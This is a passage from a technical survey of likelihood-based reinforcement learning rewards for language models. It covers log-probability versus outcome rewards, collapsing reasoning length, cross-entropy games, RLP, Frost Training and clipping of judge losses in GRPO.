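Kwiatkowski and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in February 2026. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain mathematics questions with short answers. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, each have about 50,000 examples, mostly with long answers that no program can check.

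The two baselines were SFT on the reference answers without any reasoning, and reinforcement learning with an outcome reward for an exact match. On the short-answer datasets, the main runs sampled 32 pieces of reasoning per question. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs except for SFT. Each cell shows accuracy first for greedy answers, where the model always takes its most likely next token, and then for answers sampled from its probabilities.

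| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Whole-answer probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
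| Mean per-token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |

With greedy answers, all the rewards do about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every variant based on the reference beats the outcome reward, but both log-probability variants score slightly below it for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With sampled answers, the log-probability reward scores 7 to 13 points lower than the outcome reward.

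The gap arises because a log-probability reward is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log-probability reward falls by 4.6 nats, while a probability reward falls by less than 0.01. Training on log-probability therefore favours keeping some probability on every plausible answer, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. The benefit is lower perplexity on the reference answers. For Llama on MATH, it was 2.2 after training on log-probability, 7.1 after training on whole-answer probability and 13.9 after training on the outcome reward.

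Zhou and colleagues pointed to earlier results in which methods based on log-probability did worse than outcome rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think those results came from testing with sampled answers. Their table supports this explanation, but it also means that these methods do worse for anyone who samples answers.

For the long answers, the only measure is how well the trained model predicts the reference. The next table shows the model's perplexity on the reference, where lower is better, followed in brackets by the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including formatting.

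| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Whole-answer probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean per-token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
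| Log-probability per token | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

Training on whole-answer probability had no effect on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better, but Qwen still did far worse than it did with the other methods.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. Their evidence against whole-answer probability is strong, but their evidence against RLPR's mean probability is weak. On long answers, mean probability gives a perplexity at most 0.03 worse than log-probability does. On short answers, it gives accuracy three to four points higher when answers are sampled. Log-probability's clear advantage is in predicting the short reference answers.

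*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compares a log-probability reward with an outcome reward, using Qwen2.5 models trained on 21,204 examples and tested with greedy decoding. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, both rewards raised the average score from 28.8% to 31.5%. On four general benchmarks, the log-probability reward averaged 36.4% and the outcome reward 34.6%. These results fit the February results for greedy decoding, but Piao and Park did not test for the weakness under sampling.

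GeneralThinker also gives each reasoning token its own share of the credit. It adds the correct answer to the prompt, computes the current model's log-probability for each reasoning token, and subtracts the log-probability of the same token under a frozen reference model that doesn't see the answer. Tokens with a larger difference get more credit, within limits that stop the adjustment from reversing the direction of the update. The two averages rose to 34.0% and 37.0%, but more than half of the first gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where it amounts to four extra problems out of 40. Piao and Park acknowledge that the adjustment may favour formatting or words that reveal the answer over tokens that helped.

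### When the reasoning disappears

The bracketed lengths in the second table show that every reward that worked on long answers reduced the reasoning to almost nothing, mostly under 20 tokens. The models ended up doing what SFT does and predicted the reference about as well, but training with log-probability rewards also required sampling four pieces of reasoning per question.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trace the start of this collapse to the untrained models. For 100 problems from each of two datasets, they generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning per problem with Llama and compared the length of each piece with its score. Within a problem, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. The untrained model also predicted the answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning. Training on log-probability therefore rewards shorter reasoning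 at first. On MATH, the probability of the whole answer showed no such pattern, and the reasoning did not shrink when that probability was the reward.

The reasoning became shorter at first, then recovered on the short-answer datasets but not on long answers. On MATH, Qwen's reasoning averaged 222 tokens at the start of training and 381 at the end.

Several attempted fixes failed. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for each token short of a minimum length both kept the reasoning long, but made the reference answer less likely. Another attempt first used SFT to get the model used to answering after a stretch of reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched SFT.

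Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, but they suggest that longer training might help. They report that in the original JEPO experiments, JEPO beat SFT on long answers after training for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. They also suggest that a model can work out a long answer internally while writing it, whereas a short answer leaves too few tokens for that.

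### Correct answers in other words

A correct answer can be written in many ways, but VeriFree's reward only counts the probability of the reference wording. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and after one piece of reasoning the model gives 8/5 a probability of 0.3 and the equally correct 1.6 a probability of 0.6. The model will be right 90% of the time, but the reward is 0.3. Another piece of reasoning that leads it to give 8/5 a probability of 0.5 and wrong answers the rest earns 0.5, so training reinforces the worse reasoning more.

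Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters in mathematics. They used a stronger model to generate answers to the problems in MATH and kept those that a checker accepted, which gave them several correct wordings per problem. Training Qwen3-1.7B on all of them gave slightly better results than training on one. They call this a minor limitation of their method. It may well be minor for mathematics, where an answer can take only a few forms, but the answer to a question in law or history has many more acceptable wordings.

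Yu and colleagues reply that rule-based checkers also reject correct answers in unexpected wording, and that averaging the token probabilities reduces the penalty. This reply has some merit. The judge scores each token of the reference given the tokens before it, so after an unexpected opening such as "The capital is", it can still give "Canberra" a high probability. A different word order then lowers the probabilities of only a few tokens at the start, which barely changes the average over the whole answer.

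That doesn't help when a good answer takes a different approach from the reference. Reasoning that leads to a valid proof by contradiction may barely raise the probability of a reference proof by induction. The February comparison can't show how often this happens, because its only measure of long answers is the likelihood of the reference. For short answers, it counts only exact matches, so the outcome reward also gives no credit to good answers that differ from the reference.

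### Ordinary text as the target

All of this requires a dataset of questions and answers, unless any text can serve as its own reference. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, take this approach and treat the next token of an ordinary document as the known answer. At a chosen position t, the model writes a thought z and then predicts the token xₜ that actually follows. The reward is

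r = log π(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, z) − log π̄(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the current model and π̄ is a slowly updated copy that predicts the same token without the thought. After each step, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model. A positive reward means that the current model with the thought predicted the token better than the copy did without it.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain the slow update as a compromise. A frozen copy would fall too far behind the current model, while a fully current copy would push the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. But in their published algorithm, the choice of copy can't affect training, because subtracting the average reward of several thoughts at the same position cancels the copy's score. This leaves the log-probability of the next token under the current model. The copy is still useful for measuring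 whether thinking helps.

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0% after training on a billion tokens of general text, with the reward applied at one random position per document. Ordinary training on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so a second comparison gave both methods equal computing power, which allowed 6 billion tokens for ordinary training and 170 million for RLP. RLP averaged 43.4% and ordinary training 38.0%, on a somewhat different set of scores.

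In the results Hatamizadeh and colleagues report, RLP's gains survive later training but shrink, although they say the gains compound. After both models received the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, the RLP model's lead over the original fell from 5.7 points to 3.2. For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8, so ordinary post-training supplied most of what RLP had added.

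An earlier method, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), also has the model reason about the next token, but it rewards only a correct prediction. If a thought raised the probability of the right token from 1% to 20%, it would usually still earn nothing under this method, while RLP's reward would rise by 3.0 nats. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two using equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7%.

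RLP also depended on long thoughts, whereas the reasoning on proofs vanished. With a limit of 64 tokens per thought, the trained model averaged 11.5%, well below its starting point, while a limit of 2,048 tokens gave 42.2%. The contrast with proofs fits the idea that long answers leave room for hidden work, since RLP's single target token leaves almost none.

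## Combining several losses into one score

RLP's reward compares two losses on the same token, one with a thought and one without. A single loss is rarely enough, because it reflects other factors besides the one being rewarded. For example, the loss on a solution after a hint can be low because the hint was good, or because the solution is short, uses common words or was obvious without the hint. Subtracting a second loss that those other factors affect equally removes their effect. Adding losses lets one score cover several requirements.

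### The value of a hint

Hongler and Emil define the loss difference, which they write as xed, for any two texts s and t:

xed(s|t) = xent(s) − xent(s|t)

Suppose s is the solution to a problem and t is a hint. If the judge's loss on the solution is 120 nats alone and 95 nats after the hint, the hint is worth 25 nats. It makes the solution e^25, or about 72 billion, times more likely under the judge. A misleading hint that raised the loss to 130 nats would be worth −10 nats.

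Since a loss is minus the log of a probability, the difference can also be written as

xed(s|t) = log [J(s|t) / J(s)] = log [J(t, s) / (J(t) · J(s))]

where J(t, s) is the judge's probability of t followed by s. In information theory, this quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the two texts. It is zero if t does not change the probability of s, and positive if the two appear together more often than they would by chance.

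Pointwise mutual information is normally symmetric, but a language model processes text in one direction, so xed(s|t) and xed(t|s) can differ. Hongler and Emil use this asymmetry in a game where the player picks a phrase at which to cut a story into a first part s1 and a second part s2. The reward is xed(s1|s2) − xed(s2|s1). The losses on the separate parts cancel, which leaves log J(s2, s1) − log J(s1, s2), where J is the probability under the judge model. The reward therefore favors cuts where the judge assigns the story a higher probability with its parts swapped.

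The subtraction makes scores comparable between texts. Suppose a second, easier solution has a loss of 30 nats alone and 28 after a useless hint. Ranking the hints by final loss would put the useless one first, at 28 nats against 95, while ranking them by the difference puts the useful one first, at 25 nats against 2. Hongler and Emil prefer the difference to the raw loss because it varies less from one text to the next.

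In GRPO, however, this subtraction changes nothing if every attempt in a group is a hint for the same solution, because subtracting the group average already removes the 120 nats. The subtraction helps when comparing results across prompts, or when a training method has no separate baseline for each prompt.

Subtracting the loss after the question from the loss alone does change GRPO training when the trained model writes the text whose loss is measured. Suppose the reward for an answer y to a question x is this difference, xed(y|x). With invented numbers, "It depends" has a loss of 6 nats alone and 5 after the question, so it scores 1, while a specific answer has a loss of 30 nats alone and 12 after the question, so it scores 18. The plain loss after the question would rank "It depends" higher, so using the difference would counteract the pull towards bland text in a plain likelihood reward.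 Copying the question might score higher still, though, since a drop in loss from 40 nats to 2 would score 38.

### Comparing two prompts or two judges

The same subtraction can compare two prompts. Hongler and colleagues score a statement s by

log J(s | "The following statement is true:") − log J(s | "The following statement is false:")

and classify it as true if the result is positive. Suppose the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a loss of 14 nats after the first prompt and 13 after the second, while the same statement about Canberra has losses of 16 and 19. The plain loss after the first prompt favours Sydney, perhaps because it appears more often in text. The difference is −1 for Sydney and +3 for Canberra, because the rarity of the city's name affects both losses and cancels.

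These numbers are invented, and a real judge could get the sign wrong, especially for a common misconception that many people have written as true. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging over several wordings of the prompt and the statement, but give no accuracy figures for the classifier. The 2025 games reverse the order, so the judge reads the statement first and the program then compares the losses on the words "true" and "false". If the judge's probabilities were perfectly consistent, then by Bayes' rule the two versions would differ only by a constant, the judge's general preference for one word over the other.

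A third kind of difference uses two judges:

log J_strong(y|x) − log J_weak(y|x)

Both models can predict grammar and familiar phrases, so their losses on these mostly cancel. The score therefore mainly rewards text to which the stronger model assigns high probability and the weaker one does not. Hongler and colleagues describe such continuations as more interesting, because only a clever model would produce them. The next table uses invented losses to show the advantage of this score and its main weakness.

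| Continuation | Loss under strong model (nats) | Loss under weak model (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliché | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Correct next step in a difficult argument | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Random characters | 180 | 205 | 25 |

The difference ranks the correct step above the cliché, but it ranks the random characters first. Neither model has learned accurate probabilities for such text, so a large gap between their losses may be meaningless. For this reason, Hongler and colleagues suggest limiting the loss on each token.

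The on-policy distillation reward has the same form, with the teacher as the strong model and the student as the weak one. But when both judges are frozen, the highest-scoring text still scores highest no matter how often the trained model produces it, so training still pushes the model towards a single answer.

### The general form

Hongler and Emil proposed cross-entropy games in June 2025 as a general way to write such rewards. A game is a short program with a fixed maximum number of steps. It can load a text, request text of limited length from a player, join or cut texts, and give a player a reward. A frozen judge model computes all the losses. The players are language models, one of which may be in training while the others stay fixed.

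Every reward is a sum of losses, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. A game can count a loss twice by listing it twice, but it cannot multiply losses together. Hongler and Emil say these restrictions make scores easier to normalise and keep the games from depending on delicate arithmetic.

A game can also place constraints on a player's text. One type requires a signed sum to be at least zero. Another requires the judge to assign "true" a higher probability than "false" after a statement such as "there are no common words between these texts", though ordinary code can check simple conditions like this more reliably than the judge can. In the original definition, a player who keeps breaking a constraint loses the game and receives a reward of minus infinity. A 2026 version uses a finite penalty instead.

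The simplest example is the reverse-prompt game. The program loads a text s, and the player writes a short text t, with the reward

−xent(s|t)

The player sees a continuation, s, and has to find a prompt that makes it likely, which reverses a language model's usual task. For a story about a slug exploring a garden, a good prompt might name the slug and the garden and mention a children's book. This resembles writing a summary, although the best prompt for the judge may not be readable to a person. Copying rare words from s can also win, so the more practical versions forbid prompts that share any words with s.

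Adding more losses changes the task. With three stories and the reward xed(s1|t) + xed(s2|t) + xed(s3|t), the player has to find something that helps predict all of them. Another version uses two stories and the reward

2 xed(s1|t) − xed(s2|t)

which asks for a prompt that helps with the first story and not with the second. Suppose both are about animals. The prompt "a children's story about animals" might be worth 20 nats for each, giving a reward of 20. A prompt that names the first story's main character might be worth 18 nats for the first and −1 for the second, giving 37. The subtraction penalises information that fits both stories equally.

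The same format can express familiar games if the judge can apply their rules. In a simple version of chess, the judge checks each move, and after a fixed number of turns the program compares the judge's loss on the statement that White is the likely winner with its loss on the same statement about Black. The result depends entirely on how well the judge can check moves and assess positions.

### A game with several players

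Hongler and Emil also define games in which players see different information. In their secret-sharing game, Alice sees a secret text s and writes two messages. Bob receives the first, Carol receives the second, and David receives both. Each of the three then writes a guess and earns xed(s|guess), the amount by which the guess reduces the judge's loss on the secret. Alice's reward is

2 xed(s|David's guess) − xed(s|Bob's guess) − xed(s|Carol's guess)

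David's guess has to count twice, because otherwise his success could not offset equal success by Bob and Carol. If both messages reveal the secret, each guess might be worth 55 nats, and Alice earns 110 − 110 = 0. If both messages are useless, all the guesses are worth nothing, and she again earns 0. She does best by writing messages that help only in combination. If David's guess is then worth 40 nats, Bob's 5 and Carol's 8, Alice earns 80 − 13 = 67.

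A wrong sign can reverse the purpose of such a game while the program still runs normally. In another example, two players, White and Black, extend a story. White writes two linking passages, and Black then inserts a passage between them. White's reward is the loss on the whole story, minus the losses on its two overlapping halves, plus the loss on Black's passage. Black's reward is the negative of White's. According to a comment in the code, Black should derail the story while keeping it locally consistent. But derailing the story increases the loss on the whole, which benefits White. The signs appear to be wrong, since reversing all four makes the reward match the comment.

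Hongler and Emil's experiments cover only single-player games, so there is no evidence yet on how well models learn to cooperate or compete under these rewards.

### The smallest family of games

In a game with perfect information, the players see everything. Hongler and Emil prove that, under their definitions, the perfect-information cross-entropy games are the smallest family of text games that contains the reverse-prompt game, allows texts to be joined and cut, and is closed under three operations. Closed means that applying any of these operations to games in the family gives another game in the family.

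The first operation, sequential composition, runs the steps of one game after those of another. The second, zero-summing, subtracts every reward one player receives from another player's reward. The third, adversarial rescaling, lets an opponent multiply a player's reward by any non-negative factor. The opponent would multiply a positive reward by zero and a negative one by a very large number. This turns the reward into a constraint, because the player can avoid losing only by keeping it at zero or above.

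In the proof, repeating the reverse-prompt game with different texts gives sums of losses, and zero-summing gives the opposite sign, so any signed sum can be built. Adversarial rescaling then turns signed sums into constraints. Signed sums, constraints, joining and cutting are all the parts of a cross-entropy game. Conversely, the definition of the games guarantees that the operations always produce another game in the family.

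The theorem shows that a few simple parts are enough to write every game in the family. It doesn't show that the games teach useful skills, that their scores track correctness, or that they cover every task worth training on. The family also depends on the starting game and the operations allowed. Allowing multiplication of losses, for example, would make it larger. Some games in the family are poor, such as one that rewards a player for writing the least likely text possible. Hongler and Emil do not expect every game to be playable or to improve performance elsewhere.

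### A game without achievable optimal play

One game in the family has a best move that a model cannot reliably find when it plays against its own probabilities. White writes a text s of 1,000 tokens, and Black, after reading it, writes a text t of 50 tokens. White receives xent(s|t) and Black receives −xent(s|t), so White should write a text that no 50-token introduction can make likely. A best text exists because there are finitely many texts of this length.

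Suppose the judge model also plays White and, after reading the rules, writes this best text half the time. The rules fit into 50 tokens, so Black can submit them as t. The judge then gives White's text a probability of about one half, so White earns only about 0.7 nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random string would almost certainly earn White more than 10,000 nats whatever Black wrote. This contradicts the assumption that White's text was the best one. Hongler and Emil compare this to the paradox of "the shortest sentence that cannot be described in ten words", which would itself be a ten-word description of that sentence.

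The argument works only if the judge can predict White's text from the rules. A different player with far more computing power might find a text that the judge could not predict. White can also do well without playing perfectly, as the random string shows. The paradox has little practical importance for training, but it does show that no model could learn to answer every question that its own probabilities determine. Hongler and Emil call the game ill-posed because its best moves depend on tokens with extremely low probabilities.

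### Can models learn to play?

Hongler and Emil had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 play a version of the reverse-prompt game that gives a reward of xed(s|t) for a ten-token prompt with no words from the story. The judge was GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. Each player had 32 attempts at each of 20 stories and saw the results of its earlier attempts. The best score so far, averaged over the stories, kept rising for all four models until the 17th attempt. But random variation would also raise the best score, so this does not establish that the models learned from the feedback. On some stories, scores stayed flat or fell.

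*Xent Benchmark*, a software package based on the 2025 work, ranks 12 models on games of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 65.9 points, and GPT-5 is third with 62.8. These scores measure how well the models play the games, and it would take a separate test to find out whether they predict anything else.

Hongler and Emil also trained Qwen3-8B separately on three games, with GPT2-XL as the judge: the one-story version, the three-story version and the version that subtracts the value for a second story. Training used 20,000 stories and REINFORCE, a basic method that strengthens each move according to its reward. On 600 evaluation stories, training on one game also improved scores on the others, but the one-story game helped more with the subtraction game than the reverse. This is modest evidence of transfer, since in all three games the model supplies ten tokens that help the judge predict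 a story, and the experiment didn't test any other tasks.

### Frost Training

Renard and colleagues (May 2026) studied the training method more closely, using the story-bridging game described earlier, with Qwen3-14B as both judge and trained model. The original gap was 24 tokens long, so the trained model can't simply reproduce the missing text in its eight tokens. With x as the eight-token opening, y as the bridge and z as the later 64-token stretch, the reward is

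R(y) = −xent(y|x) − xent(z|x, y)

The first loss measures how well the bridge follows from the opening, and the second measures how well the rest of the story follows from the bridge.

Plain GRPO can only learn from bridges that the trained model happens to write. Frost Training, named after Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken", also tries nearby alternatives. The trained model writes four bridges, and the judge scores them. The program then computes the gradient of the score with respect to the vector that represents each token, and uses it to estimate the score after replacing a token u with another token v:

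estimated score = R(y) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇R

Here e_u and e_v are the vectors for the two tokens, and ∇R is the gradient at that position. With four bridges of eight positions each and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are nearly five million possible replacements. One backward pass through the judge gives the estimates for all of them.

The estimates are rough because the judge's response is nonlinear. The program therefore discards any replacement that the trained model gives a probability below 0.0001, picks the four with the highest estimates of the rest, and has the judge score those exactly. An edited bridge replaces the original only if its exact score is higher. GRPO then updates the trained model on the resulting four bridges.

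Before any training, Renard and colleagues compared this rule with other ways of choosing edits for 128 stories. Random edits barely improved the best score. The filtered gradient rule gave the best results for every number of edits tried, and its lead over the next-best rule grew from about one nat with a single edit to about two with 128. One of the alternatives picked the tokens with the highest probability under the trained model, so the gradient contributes information that those probabilities do not.

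The main training comparison used five random seeds for each method. Frost Training sampled four bridges and tested four edits, while plain GRPO sampled eight bridges, so both needed eight forward passes through the judge per story. Frost Training also needed a backward pass, which the researchers say requires little compute. They did not match the running times of the two methods.

Throughout training, the best of eight sampled bridges scored higher with Frost Training than with plain GRPO. The mean rewards stayed close, and plain GRPO's ended slightly higher in some runs. The table gives results for 30 stories after 8,000 steps.

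| Measure | Frost Training | Plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of eight bridges | −172.8 | −181.5 |
| Loss on the bridge (nats) | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| Loss on the later text (nats) | 161.7 | 164.1 |
| Variance of scores | 81.9 | 13.6 |
| Entropy per token (nats) | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The two losses add up to 182.9 nats for Frost Training and 184.0 for plain GRPO, a gap of 1.1 nats, compared with a gap of 8.8 nats for the best score. Frost Training's bridges are slightly less likely themselves, but they make the later text more likely by a larger amount.

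Much of the gap in best scores comes from variety, since plain GRPO's eight bridges often had identical scores. But Frost Training also had the higher best score for 10 of the 11 stories where GRPO's best bridge did more than repeat the opening. These gains matter if the judge can pick the best of several samples, but make little difference to someone who takes only one, because the average reward is similar for both methods.

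A higher score doesn't always mean a better bridge, either. One story began "Once upon a time, in a village" and later continued "and learning new things every day!" Plain GRPO's best bridge was ", there lived a curious kiwi named", which scored −151.7, while Frost Training's was "there lived a curious Kiwi who loved", which scored −157.2. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that neither connects properly to the later text.

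They did not test general writing, reasoning, question answering or any other ability outside the game, and they tried no other games or models. All their results are judge scores, the spread of those scores, or the entropy of the trained model's output. Results were similar with bridges of four and 12 tokens and with larger groups. The experiment is good evidence that the judge's gradient helps a model find high-scoring text, but it is still unknown whether learning to do so makes the model more useful.

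### The cognitive training proposal

In March 2026, Hongler and colleagues proposed cognitive training, in which one language model would write new cross-entropy games and another would train on them in sequence. At each step, the system would choose the game with the highest value of (qd + bp)/l. Here q is the game's quality, measured by how much training on it improves performance on earlier games, d is its novelty, or how much it teaches that earlier games did not, b is the improvement on an outside benchmark, p is the weight given to that benchmark, and l is the length of the game's code. They derive the formula from assumptions about how such a value should behave, including that quality and novelty should be multiplied. They also conjecture that cross-entropy games can approximate any sequence of tasks with checkable rewards, and that a capable enough system could keep discovering relevant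 new skills without limit. The only experiment is a toy simulation with no language model, in which each of 256 games is a list of numbers for how much it uses and improves each of 64 skills. Over 2,048 training steps, choosing games by the formula beat choosing them at random if novelty had enough weight, while considering only quality did slightly worse than random. But practice in the simulation can never reduce a skill, so training on one game never harms another. The simulation therefore can't test whether real models would keep improving, or whether skills learned from a judge's losses would transfer to other tasks.

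## Clipping and squashing the score

Most of the rewards described so far use the judge's losses unmodified. Since a loss has no upper limit, one very unlikely token can outweigh the rest of a text. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. Reward squashing applies a function that flattens part of the score's range. Either step can make a reward steadier, but it also changes which answers training reinforces, and the effect depends on how GRPO then processes the scores.

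### Why raw losses make poor rewards

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one contains a rare surname. If the judge assigns the surname a probability of one in a billion, that token alone adds 20.7 nats to the loss, as much as 27 tokens at the mean loss of 0.77 nats used earlier. At a probability of one in a million, it would add 13.8 nats. The reward therefore depends heavily on the difference between these two probabilities, which the judge's training put almost no pressure on it to learn.

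A judge is trained to reduce its expected loss, which errors on rare tokens hardly affect. If a token's true probability is one in a billion and the judge assigns it one in a million, the expected loss rises by about a millionth of a nat. If the true probability is 50% and the judge assigns 40%, the expected loss rises by 0.02 nats, about 20,000 times as much. But the error on the rare token changes the reward by 6.9 nats when that token appears, compared with 0.22 nats for the common token.

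The harm depends on whether the reward subtracts or adds the loss. A plain likelihood reward subtracts it, so noise at low probabilities arbitrarily lowers the reward for names, numbers and unusual words. A signed sum can also add a loss, and the trained model then gains reward by finding tokens to which the judge gives unreasonably low probabilities. Hongler and Emil consider the simplest case, a game that rewards the highest possible loss on a text of fixed length. They expect the winning texts to look random, because nothing forced the judge to estimate such low probabilities precisely. The noise does not average out, because training reinforces whichever texts the errors give higher rewards.

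### A limit on each token

Hongler and colleagues suggest a remedy in a short remark in their 2026 paper. The program replaces any token probability below a small floor ε by ε, so the loss on a token becomes

min( −log J(token), −log ε )

They give no value for ε. A floor of 0.0001 reduces the loss on the surname with a probability of one in a billion from 20.7 nats to 9.21, the maximum possible with that floor.

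Clipping can fix the comparison of a strong and a weak judge from the previous section, where a string of random characters came first with a difference of 25 nats and the correct step in an argument scored only 12. Suppose the string has 16 tokens, each with a loss of 11.25 nats under the strong judge and 12.8 under the weak one. With a limit of 9.21 nats per token, the string has the same loss under both judges, so its score falls to zero. The correct step keeps its 12 nats as long as none of its tokens has a loss above the limit. The choice of ε matters, because a looser limit of 11.9 nats would leave the random string with a score of 10.4 nats.

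The limit also reduces how much a single token can add to a hint's score. If a name in the solution has a loss of 20.7 nats without the hint and 0.7 nats with it, that token adds 20 nats to the score. With a probability floor of 0.0001, it adds 8.5.

Clipping each token's loss can reverse the ranking of two texts. For example, a text with token losses of 0.1 and 20 nats has a total loss of 20.1, while a text with losses of 6 and 6 has a total of 12, so a likelihood reward is higher for the second text. Clipping at 9.21 nats changes the totals to 9.31 and 12, which makes the reward higher for the first. The new ranking is probably better if the 20-nat loss came from a rare surname in an otherwise predictable sentence, but it is worse if the loss came from a nonsensical word, because clipping reduces the penalty for a serious error.

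A program could limit the total score instead. An increasing function of the total, such as a clip, can create ties but can't reverse the order of two answers. But totals vary widely between prompts. Renard and colleagues list the scores of eight bridges for each of several stories after Frost Training. The bridges for the story set in Astoria scored between −174.1 and −198.3, and those for the kiwi story between −157.2 and −172.6. A lower limit of −170 would give all eight Astoria bridges the same score, removing the training signal, but would change only three of the kiwi scores. A limit on each token avoids this problem. The scores cover 72 tokens with an average loss of about 2.5 nats, so a per-token limit of 9.21 nats would affect only tokens with unusually high loss. Renard and colleagues trained on the log-likelihood without any limit.

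### Games whose best moves survive clipping

In their 2025 paper, Hongler and Emil used the same limit to decide whether a game makes sense. They call a game ε-well-posed if clipping the judge's probabilities at ε leaves the player's best strategy unchanged. The idea comes from optimisation. If a computer tries to maximise a function with no upper bound, it will still return a number, but that number depends on the computer's precision and is no use for understanding the function. A text game always has a highest score, because there are finitely many texts of a given length, but the text that achieves it may only reflect a quirk of the judge.

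Their underlying requirement is that a little noise in the judge's probabilities should not change how anyone plays. Adding one in a million to a token probability of 0.3 changes its loss by about 0.000003 nats. Adding the same amount to a probability of one in a billion cuts the loss from 20.7 nats to 13.8. A strategy that depends on the size of such large losses will fail when the noise is added. Clipping is a simpler way to test for this dependence.

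Hongler and Emil set ε to one divided by the vocabulary size, a choice they describe as reasonable but fairly arbitrary. No token then counts as less likely than it would be under a uniform random guess. The limit per token is 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

The game that rewards the highest possible loss fails this test. After clipping, every text made entirely of tokens below the floor gets the same top score, so the choice among them no longer matters. The game from the previous section that has no achievable optimal play also fails.

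In most games, however, nobody can compute the best strategy, which the definition requires. The definition is also of little use for a model partway through training. A game could meet it even though a half-trained model earns most of its reward from badly estimated probabilities, or fail it because of texts that training never reaches. A more practical check is whether clipping changes how the score ranks the texts that the model actually writes.

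### One bad answer in a GRPO group

Suppose the judge scores four answers to a prompt at −1, −2, −3 and −40. The scores have an average of −11.5 and a standard deviation of 16.5, so GRPO in its original form gives the answers advantages of 0.64, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73. Clipping the scores at −5 changes the advantages to 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52.

Clipping hardly changes the bad answer's advantage. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed √3 (about 1.73) in magnitude, because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation that divides it. But without clipping, the bad score squeezes the other three advantages together. The gap between the best answer and the third is only 0.12, so training reinforces them almost equally. Clipping widens the gap to 1.35, and training then slightly discourages the third answer.

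If the method subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the experiments of Renard and colleagues, the advantages are 10.5, 9.5, 8.5 and −28.5. Clipping changes them to 1.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. The gaps between the three good answers stay at one nat. Without clipping, however, the push against the bad answer is almost 13 times as strong, and the bad answer's score gives all three good answers a large positive push.

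Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor multiplying them, so adding 100 to every reward or measuring losses in bits rather than nats has no effect. These steps don't cancel a nonlinear function such as clipping, because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. In the clipped group above, the gap between −3 and −40 shrinks from 37 to 2, while the gap between −1 and −2 stays the same.

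Hongler and colleagues' formula for choosing games assumes that multiplying all of a game's rewards by a positive constant leaves training unchanged, which they say holds for GRPO-style training with centred and normalised rewards. It does not hold if the method only subtracts the average reward, because doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the KL penalty and doubling the size of the update.

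Shifting every score by a constant matters again when a nonlinear function follows. In the example, subtracting 3 from every score and then clipping at −5 gives −4, −5, −5 and −5, so the second and last answers now have the same score.

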